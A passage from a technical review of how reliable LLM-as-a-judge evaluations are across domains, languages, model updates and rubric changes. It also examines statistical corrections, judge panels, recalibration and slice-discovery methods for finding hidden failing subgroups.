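Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied both checks on a large scale in *CulturalRiddles*. Native speakers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country. One German riddle asks for the "name of the German 9/11", and the answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. Dozens of AI models and configurations tried to solve the riddles, and native speakers graded most of their answers. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded samples of the same answers.

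In 19 communities, a second native speaker regraded some of the answers, 4,018 in total. The two humans agreed with a kappa of 0.80, and each AI judge agreed with the humans at 0.79 to 0.81, so overall the judges were about as reliable as a native speaker.

Judge–human kappa varied widely across communities, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. But human–human kappa varied at least as much, from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, so noisy labels could explain part of the variation in judge–human kappa. Some answers are also hard to grade. Where the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the humans disagreed 27% of the time, about eight times as often as elsewhere.

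Kappa is also hard to compare across communities because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and fails 95% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.85 where half the answers are correct, but 0.61 where only 5% are. Swahili and Luganda were among the eight hardest communities, in which the models' average accuracy was between 4% and 14%. The low Swahili figure may therefore partly reflect how rarely the models were right, and the perfect Luganda figure probably rests on few correct answers.

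The judges do seem to be at fault when they reject valid alternatives to the reference answer. Each judge rejected 25–29% of the answers that native speakers had marked as valid but different from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers marked simply as correct. Native speakers know when a game or dish has two names, but the judges seem to rely on the one in the reference answer. This makes them too strict wherever such alternatives are common. The judges also shared about two thirds of their errors, so a second judge often repeats the first one's mistake.

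*JuICE* (2026), a test of whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in long texts, found that they caught surface errors much more reliably than errors that take cultural interpretation to recognise. But the number and difficulty of errors differ between countries, and *JuICE* warns against reading its country scores as a measure of how well judges understand each culture.

### Retail and telecom

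Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with three human annotators. All five scored 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, about half in retail and half in telecom. The analysis covers ten measures, such as efficiency, safety and the number of turns the agent needed to recover from an error.

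In retail, the judges gave high average scores on roughly the same measures as the humans. The correlation between the human and judge averages was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, compared with 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. However, the number of recovery turns is on a larger scale than the other nine measures and largely determines the retail correlations. Without it, the published averages give correlations of about 0.70 and 0.76 in retail and 0.43 and 0.44 in telecom. With only nine measures, the remaining difference could be chance.

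The safety scores are better evidence. One measure rates how safely the agent handles actions that can't be undone. In telecom, the human baseline was 0.99, but both judges averaged about 0.2. In retail, the baseline was 0.69, and the judges gave 0.51 and 0.43. Human disagreement can't explain the telecom gap, since all three annotators averaged at least 0.79 in every telecom setting. Singh and colleagues suspect that the rubric is ambiguous about transfers to a human agent. For a locked SIM card, a transfer is the safe and correct step, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the job.

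In one telecom setting, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 recovery turns, so a judge that differs from one of them on this measure may be no worse than the other two.

### What happens when the judge is replaced

There is little evidence on whether changing the judge affects some domains more than others. The four studies described here cover about a dozen version changes, but none tracks subjects such as medication and tax within one product. In two of them, the old and new versions can be compared only by subtracting published results.

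Norman and colleagues' results include three generations of OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Across the three, kappa on MT-Bench hardly changed (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench it rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61. A developer who validated each new model on MT-Bench alone would have seen almost no change, although the judge had become far better at recognising correct answers. A decline could go unnoticed in the same way.

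Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three datasets of paired answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between consecutive releases, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. This is the best evidence that some updates leave a judge nearly unchanged. But these results cover whole datasets, and a small domain within one could have shifted much more.

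Sunkavalli's essay scores allow the most detailed comparison. The table shows how much each update changed a judge's average score, as a percentage of the scale. A positive number means the newer version was more lenient.

| Update | Portuguese exam | English set 1 | English set 2 | English set 7 | English set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3 | +0.2 | −2.5 | +7.9 | +7.6 |
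| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5 | +16.9 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1 | +1.3 | +5.8 | −11.4 | −3.9 |

Three of the four updates were clearly uneven. Llama's average over the four English sets fell by only two points because a rise of almost six points on one set partly cancelled a fall of more than eleven on another. The Sonnet update made the judge much harsher on the Portuguese essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones. The Opus update changed little anywhere.

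Sunkavalli doesn't report error margins for these differences, but on the Portuguese essays the effect of an update typically varied by 5–10% of the scale from essay to essay. If the English essays vary by a similar amount, the standard error for a set of 350 is about 0.5% of the scale or less, so the larger differences are unlikely to be chance. Their cause is less certain, because the Portuguese and English prompts used different kinds of rubric. Rewording the English prompt also changed which judges were strictest, so another prompt might produce a different pattern.

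Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, fixed their analysis plan in advance and had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, but its scores no longer separated good ones from bad ones. On 48 pieces of code review, the same update made the judge more lenient but didn't make it give nearly all of them the same score, so a team that tested the new version only on code would have missed the problem.

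In Zhang and Yang's Gemma result, opposite shifts on weak and strong proposals largely cancelled out in the average. Moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 made the judge 0.11 standard deviations stricter on average, too little to distinguish from no change. But it became 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This may well be an improvement, since the new version separates weak from strong proposals more widely. The third model, Qwen, became more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Zhang and Yang caution that three updates are too few to show how judges usually change.

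### What happens when the instructions change

A developer can also change a judge by adding rules to its rubric. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether a judge applies a rule differently when the prompt includes other rules. They used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and 500 conversations between users and AI models. Six judges checked each conversation against one rule at a time, and then against all 57 in a single prompt.

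Depending on the judge, 65–79% of the rules produced significantly different results when the judge saw all 57 rules together instead of one at a time. The judge almost always found fewer violations with the full set. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the model calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. In another case on Liao and colleagues' project page, a model tells a "buzzed" user to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it saw the single rule, but with the full set it decided that the model was encouraging safe behaviour.

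All six judges became more lenient on at least ten rules, but on each of four others, at least one judge became stricter. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as being concise or warm, but some of the highest-priority rules also shifted, including one on preventing imminent harm. A company that added rules about tone to its rubric might therefore make its judge more lenient on medical advice without editing the medical rule.

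Liao and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so they measured a shift in the judges' behaviour, not their error. The more lenient reading may sometimes be right. For example, a judge that sees only "be concise" may fail a long answer whose length another rule requires. It is harder to argue that the lenient reading is right in the melatonin case.

The shift seems to come from how the judges read individual rules. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the list. But the verdicts in the list differed from those the judges gave when they were given each rule alone.

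With two rules, the overall verdict conflicted with the separate checks in roughly 10–30% of conversations, and with all 57, in 40–80%. Some of this increase occurs because more checks create more chances for error. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of conversations under any single rule will wrongly flag about 44% of them at least once over 57 independent checks. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence.

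Telling the judge to go through every rule in turn reduced the conflicts for three judges and increased them for two. Rewriting the rules worked better with Gemma 4, the only judge on which Liao and colleagues tried it. The two best rewrites stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. They removed the conflict in 18% and 21% of new conversations and introduced a conflict in 4%.

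## Do statistical corrections, judge panels or extra benchmarks solve the problem?

Four common remedies for an imperfect judge don't fix a failure in one domain unless they use human labels from that domain. A developer can correct the pass rate for the judge's known errors, let several judges vote, recalibrate the judge's confidence scores, or test the judge on more benchmarks. Each can improve the average result without fixing a failure in a domain such as medication, and the first two can make that failure worse.

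### Correcting the pass rate

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can work backward from its pass rate, p, to the true share of good answers, θ. Solving the earlier formula for the expected pass rate gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. The developer estimates the two rates from a sample with human labels, then corrects the pass rate on a much larger set of unlabelled answers.

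The correction works reasonably well on the Japanese safety test. On the first model's responses, the judge had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 51%. The judge passed 97.25% of the second model's responses, while the annotators accepted 92.5%. Correcting that pass rate with the error rates from the first model gives 94.6%, which removes more than half of the error. The remaining error comes from the judge's lower specificity on the second model's responses, which was only 37%.

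A larger mismatch can make the correction harmful. Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% when pooled over all domains, but its specificity on medication is 60%. If half of the medication answers are good, the judge passes

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

of them. Correcting this with the pooled rates gives

(0.65 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.6875.

The true pass rate is 50%, but the judge passes 65% of answers, and the correction raises that to about 69%. With pooled rates of 90%, the formula moves every result away from 50%, because errors at those rates would have pulled the pass rate toward 50%. On medication, the judge's leniency had already pushed the rate up. If 80% of the medication answers were good, the uncorrected pass rate would happen to be right, and the correction would raise it to 87.5%.

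Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains after a correction with borrowed rates:

[θ × (domain sensitivity − pooled sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (pooled specificity − domain specificity)] / (pooled sensitivity + pooled specificity − 1).

In the medication example, this is (0.5 × 0.3) / 0.8, or about 19 points. The denominator is small when the judge is poor overall, which magnifies any mismatch.

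Real judges' error rates do differ this much between subjects. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges read a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without its final answer, and decide whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler checked their decisions against the answer key. The table shows how Mistral Large judged answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Pooling the four subjects gives a sensitivity of about 89% and a specificity of about 53%, and the last column applies those rates to each subject.

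| Subject | Sensitivity | Specificity | True accuracy | Judge's pass rate | After pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95% | 57% | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Biology | 99% | 40% | 72% | 83% | 85% |
| Law | 84% | 34% | 31% | 70% | 54% |
| Engineering | 65% | 80% | about 37% | about 37% | about −23% |

The correction helps in law, makes the estimate slightly worse in maths and biology, and gives an impossible result in engineering. Fiedler describes the judge's pass rate in engineering as close to the true rate, which at these error rates means both were about 37%. Hiding the final answer made the judge's task unusually hard, and neither model is strong by current standards, so a better judge would probably produce less extreme results. The correction would still be wrong wherever the judge's error rates differed from the pooled ones.

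The same problem arises when a developer borrows error rates from another model's answers. Fiedler used the rates from Qwen's answers to correct the scores of both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

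Much smaller differences can matter when two versions of a product are close in quality. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity whose sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's answers. A real two-point improvement then looks like a quarter-point loss.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the two error rates. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the method measures the difference between the judge's pass rate and the human pass rate on labelled answers, then subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers. But if the labelled answers come from all domains, that difference is also an average and can be wrong for medication.

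### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, so a panel provides less information than the same number of independent judges would.

The usual way to measure this is the effective number of votes. Suppose there are n judges, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average vote is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore worth

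n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The ten judges were five small open models, each with two prompts, but sharing a model doesn't seem to explain the correlation, because on the same data, judges built on the same model had no more errors in common than judges built on different ones.

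Stronger judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times the usual rate. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar pattern across more than 350 models, with more accurate models sharing more errors even when their developers and designs differed.

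*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on sets of 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, each labeled by 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. On one set, all nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them, though independent judges would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

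| Question set | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because a developer needs human labels to know which judge is best. People also disagree about many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel also scored lower than its best member (92.7% versus 95.5%) on RewardBench, where the correct answers are more clear-cut.

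A panel can fail in one domain even if its members' errors are independent. In the earlier cancellation example, the new judge caught only a quarter of the bad medication answers. Three independent judges with that same rate would catch 16% by majority vote, and nine would catch 5%. Ameur and colleagues point out that, with repeated votes, taking the majority moves accuracy on each kind of item further from 50%. A panel therefore improves accuracy in domains where its members are mostly right and reduces it where they are mostly wrong.

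Failing an answer whenever any judge objects would work better here. Three independent judges would then catch 58% of the bad medication answers. But if each judge passed 90% of good answers, the panel would reject 27% of them. The gain would also shrink if the judges missed the same bad answers, which may be common in medicine. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a different type of judge had made on HealthBench, a medical test set. Three language-model judges repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the baseline rate.

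The effective number of votes is itself an average over all the items, so it can also hide a concentrated failure. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on a fifth of 2,000 pairs. They chose pairs on which judges with a strong position bias had picked the answer that the reversal made wrong. The panel's majority was wrong on nearly all of these pairs, yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Because the failure was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often the measure misleads in practice.

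### Recalibrating in one domain for use in another

Some judges give a probability that an answer is correct instead of a pass or fail. The probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that get a score of 0.8 are correct. A developer can improve poor calibration by using labelled answers to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into more accurate probabilities. However, a curve fitted in domains where labels are plentiful may not be accurate in others.

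In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They fitted curves in one domain and applied them in another, for 1,176 transfers in total.

The accuracy gap, the difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers, was a weak predictor of when a transfer would fail. In the main experiment, the correlation between the gap and the change in error was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09.

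The gap is a poor guide. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75 in each of two domains. In the first domain, the scores match how often the answers are correct. In the second, answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time, and answers scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct in each domain, so the gap is zero, even though the judge's probabilities are badly wrong in the second.

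Afrin and Shihab also built a statistical certificate that rejects a transferred curve when the data show that its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. It made no false rejections in their simulations, but it was too conservative to be much use. With 1,024 labels in each domain, it detected only 13% of the bad transfers, and with 256 or fewer, it detected none.

Fitting the curve with a few labels from the target domain worked better. Temperature scaling with 16 target labels made the probabilities worse than the judge's raw scores in 9% of the main transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling with source-domain labels. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of target labels because the scaling methods also differ. Switching from source to target labels reduced harmful transfers from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling, but only from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling, a difference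 that could be due to chance. Temperature scaling only stretches or compresses the scores around 0.5, while Platt scaling can also shift them all up or down. The right shift probably depends on how many answers are good in the domain.

Most of the judges were small open models, and even smaller models wrote the answers. Nearly all the labels came from fixed rules, such as matching the expected answer or running unit tests, and each domain had only 40 items. The one frontier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with better probabilities, and Platt scaling fitted on another domain made them worse on average. Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved them in every domain. This suggests target labels remain useful for stronger judges, though one judge is little evidence.

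*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) recalibrates a judge for many groups of items at once, so that the average doesn't hide errors in one group. The method reduced calibration error even in groups the researchers hadn't specified, and made the judge more accurate. But its guarantee covers only groups whose errors the method can detect from the information it has about each item. If nothing in that information separates medication answers from the rest, the method can't correct the judge's errors on them.

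### Adding benchmarks

Another benchmark helps only if it covers the affected domain. A benchmark with no medication answers can't measure how well the judge grades them. Averaging all the results together may even make the problem harder to see. Suppose the company adds 4,000 general questions to its 1,000 labelled answers. Medication's share falls from 5% to 1%, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on medication answers lowers the average by 0.2 points instead of one.

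The 2026 paper *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits to a judge's rubric can preserve its benchmark performance while reducing its accuracy in other domains by up to 27.9%.

A benchmark from the right field may still not show how lenient a judge is on the company's own cases, because leniency can vary between sets of cases in the same field, as GPT-5's did in medicine. For example, a benchmark of medical exam questions could miss a judge's leniency toward a chatbot that suggests the wrong dose. To cover medication, the company needs a benchmark with the kinds of questions its users ask and enough bad answers to show whether the judge catches them.

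### What the remedies do achieve

Correcting the pass rate works well when the labelled answers resemble the answers being graded. Lee and colleagues tried it on win rates from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the correction reduced the bias for all six models tested. But none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough to make the corrected figure more precise than a plain average of the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, the correction did reduce the number of human labels needed.

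With random audits, developers don't need to borrow error rates. People label a random sample of the new answers, and the developer uses the judge's mistakes on that sample to adjust the overall result. If an answer had a one-in-ten chance of selection, any mistake on it counts ten times. In a simulation with four AI agents, Ameur and colleagues found that success rates estimated with borrowed error rates were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the average error for each agent stayed below 0.3 points. The same method can give an unbiased figure for medication if the audit includes enough medication answers.

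Panels can reduce random errors, and some beat their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. They were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Disagreement within a panel can also show a team which answers to send to human reviewers. On Kohli's MNLI questions, the majority was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% of the time when they didn't. But reviewing only the disputed answers would miss the bad medication answers that every judge passes.

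Recalibration makes a judge's probabilities more trustworthy, and 16 labels are fewer than the 50 the company already has for medication. But the usual methods keep answers in the same order, so they can't correct a judge that scores a dangerous answer above a safe one. They can also lead to worse decisions if the team keeps its old cutoff. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling fitted on other domains cut the share of answers above the 0.5 cutoff from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost by more than 40%.

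An extra benchmark gives direct evidence about the domains it covers if the team reports results for each domain separately. For example, two judges that nearly tied on MT-Bench differed widely on JudgeBench.

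## How can a failing subgroup be found when nobody has labelled it?

A developer can look for patterns in the judge's errors by reading them or by having software group similar ones. Both approaches have uncovered serious failures that an average hid. But the software often misses failing groups, even in tests where researchers already know which groups are failing. A group picked out for its errors also usually looks worse than it is, so the developer has to test it again on fresh labelled answers.

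In the running example, the company had a medication label, so it could see that the new judge's accuracy on those answers had fallen from 90% to 70%. Suppose most of the errors are in a narrower group that nobody labelled. Of the 50 medication answers, 14 are about doses for children. The judge passes all 14, but 12 of them are bad according to the human labels. It makes only three errors on the other 36. The 70% is therefore an average of 14% accuracy on children's doses and 92% on the other medication answers.

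### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, so a model can do well on the label overall but badly on one kind. Using three methods, they found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of X-rays.

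In schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test set with them. One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but a radiologist's labels showed that it detected only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures therefore made up about 7 of the 12 that the model missed, although they were only 13% of the total. Schema completion can only find failures in subclasses that the expert thinks to list, and the labelling is slow.

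In error auditing, a person reads the model's mistakes and looks for something they have in common. A radiologist did this for a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that treats the condition. The patients without a drain were mostly untreated and in the most danger. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. An audit like this depends on the auditor noticing the pattern, which is harder when the subgroup is rare.

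Algorithmic measurement uses software to form the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means, a standard clustering method, on the pneumothorax model's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a person who looked at both would probably have spotted the difference. The same method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model's AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but the clusters hardly separated either group from the rest. The low AUC for joint disease may be partly due to the labels, which marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

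Developers who read the cases their judge got wrong are already doing a small error audit. They can also automate part of schema completion. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses models to predict tags for each medical image, such as the patient's age group or the image quality, and corrects the predicted probabilities with a small hand-tagged set. A developer could similarly have a language model tag each answer by subject, the patient's age and whether it names a dose, then check some of the tags by hand, though someone still has to choose which tags to use.

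### How automatic slice discovery works

Early methods for finding weak slices also relied on recorded tags, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains, so they couldn't find a group that nobody had thought to record. Newer methods usually work in four steps:

1. Embed the items. A model turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar numbers.
2. Group the embeddings, often taking the errors into account.
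3. Describe what the members of each group have in common.
4. Apply the same grouping rule to fresh labelled items and measure the error rate there.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) describe GEORGE, a 2020 method that clusters the internal features of the classifier under test. They found that standard clustering often missed small groups, which frequently had the worst performance. GEORGE therefore makes more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. Accuracy in its worst cluster was a better estimate of accuracy on the true worst subclass than overall accuracy was, with less than half the error on average across four image tasks.

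Sohoni and colleagues also explain why clustering should work. A classifier's prediction depends only on its internal features. If it makes more errors on one subclass, that subclass's features must differ from those of the others, and the larger the accuracy gap, the easier the subclasses are to separate. This argument is weaker when a developer rents a judge from another company, because the developer can't see the judge's internal features and has to use another model's embeddings, which may not capture whatever misled the judge.

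Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, needs only the model's outputs. It assumes that each item belongs to one of several hidden slices, and looks for the slices that make the observed data most likely. The likelihood of an item is the sum, over all slices, of

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ.

If γ is zero, Domino groups items by content alone. If γ is very large, it groups them only by label and prediction, so all the false passes end up together whatever they are about. A value in between gives groups with similar content and the same type of error. To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

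### How often the methods find a known slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, each with at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. A crude method that sorted items only by label and prediction did better than Domino when the model had relied on a misleading correlation, as the pneumothorax model did with drains.

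*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the same type of classifier, using four image datasets that each had two known failing slices. The first number in the table is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the matching known slice. The second is the same share for all the group's members.

| Method | Birds and backgrounds | Faces | Cats and dogs | Pairs of digits |
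|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 11% / 3% | 17% / 13% | 21% / 16% | 5% / 8% |
| Spotlight | 5% / 4% | 0% / 9% | 20% / 10% | 5% / 1% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| HiBug2 | 20% / 25% | 55% / 51% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 56% |
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |

In Domino's result on birds, most of the group's ten typical images belonged to the known slice, but 83% of the whole group did not. A person who looked at only those ten could name the slice correctly and still be badly wrong about its size and error rate.

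CB-SLICE did best overall. It works only with classifiers that first predict a set of human-readable attributes, and it had an advantage here because those attributes included the ones that defined the failing slices, such as the background behind a bird. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a judge may not have the right attribute in the set.

These tests are also easier than real use in other respects. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mostly cover image classification with simple misleading correlations. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that one planted weakness is easier to find than several at once, and a real model probably has several.

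There is less evidence on text. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) found that classic clustering matched human groupings of text errors poorly, while having a language model build up the list of error types worked much better. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an annotator guided the search by judging whether items selected by software belonged to a suspected slice. On toxic-language data, this worked about as well with 2–10% of the slice labels as with all of them.

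### Clustering a judge's mistakes

A developer should search for false passes and false fails separately, because the rule that makes a judge too strict may be unrelated to the one that makes it too lenient. *CASPER* (2026) describes a similar approach for classifiers, which clusters positive and negative examples separately to find groups with similar errors. When answers already have tags, *FairTree* (2026) can also find directional error. It looks for groups where a model's performance changes and separates bias, which leans one way, from variance.

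In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge sorted errors in AI-written citations into three classes, and a person relabelled 521 of its verdicts, disagreeing with 102. In 44 of those cases the judge chose a harsher class than the person did, and in one it chose a milder class. Most of the disagreements arose because the judge was too strict about the type of publication or treated the preprint and published version of the same work as different works. A person could find these patterns by reading the cases, without any clustering.

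Almost none of this showed in the final result. Replacing the judge's labels with human labels changed overall citation accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, largely because simple text matching had already settled 94% of the fields without the judge.

A cluster of errors alone doesn't show that a judge has a high error rate on that kind of item. If the software finds 12 false passes about children's doses, but the judge correctly failed 200 other bad answers on the topic, the 12 are a small problem. So the developer has to turn the cluster's description into a rule, apply it to every answer that people labelled bad, and calculate what share of the matching answers the judge passed. In the running example, the rule matches 12 bad answers, and the judge passed all of them.

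*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use slice discovery tools, found that even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted it. Different people also explained the same slice differently, so it helps to have two people describe each slice independently and to test both descriptions.

The choice of text to embed also affects which failures are easy to find. Embedding the user's question would probably group answers by subject, which would help find a failure on children's doses. It would help less with the Japanese safety test, where the judge often passed harmful responses that opened with a warning, because those responses could be about any subject. Embedding the response or the judge's explanation might work better there.

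To find drift and not just old weaknesses, the developer can cluster only the negative flips, the errors that are new since the update.

Language models can help sort the errors, but they may overlook unfamiliar kinds. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a panel of eight AI judges and a group of people sorted clusters of texts by the disinformation narrative they contained. The panel agreed with the human majority about as well as the people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.64. But in one dataset, people marked 76 clusters as relevant and unlike any known narrative, and the panel unanimously recognised only 12 of them. A developer looking for a new type of failure should therefore also read the errors that a model has assigned to familiar categories.

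### Checking many overlapping groups

Another approach is to check every combination of tags. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows why checking single tags is not enough. Suppose a classifier accepts all black men and white women but rejects all black women and white men. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on both. Similarly, a judge could look normal on medication answers overall and on Spanish answers overall, yet be far too lenient on medication answers in Spanish.

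Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for such groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance. If a judge is unusually lenient on some group of bad answers, knowing whether an answer is in that group helps predict whether the judge will pass it. Conversely, a rule that predicts which bad answers the judge will pass picks out a group on which the judge is unusually lenient or strict. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find such rules, even if the rules only combine yes/no tags. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that it is hard even to determine whether such a group exists, without identifying it.

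This result concerns the worst case, and a developer with few tags can ignore it. A group can require, exclude or ignore each tag, so ten yes/no tags give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups, and a laptop can check them all. For larger problems, Kearns and colleagues found that ordinary learning methods such as regression worked well on real data. A shortage of labels is the more likely obstacle. Ten tags have 1,024 complete combinations, so the company's 1,000 answers would average about one per combination.

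Formal guarantees therefore make allowances for small groups. Kearns and colleagues' definition for false positives, which for a judge are false passes, requires that every group g satisfy

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

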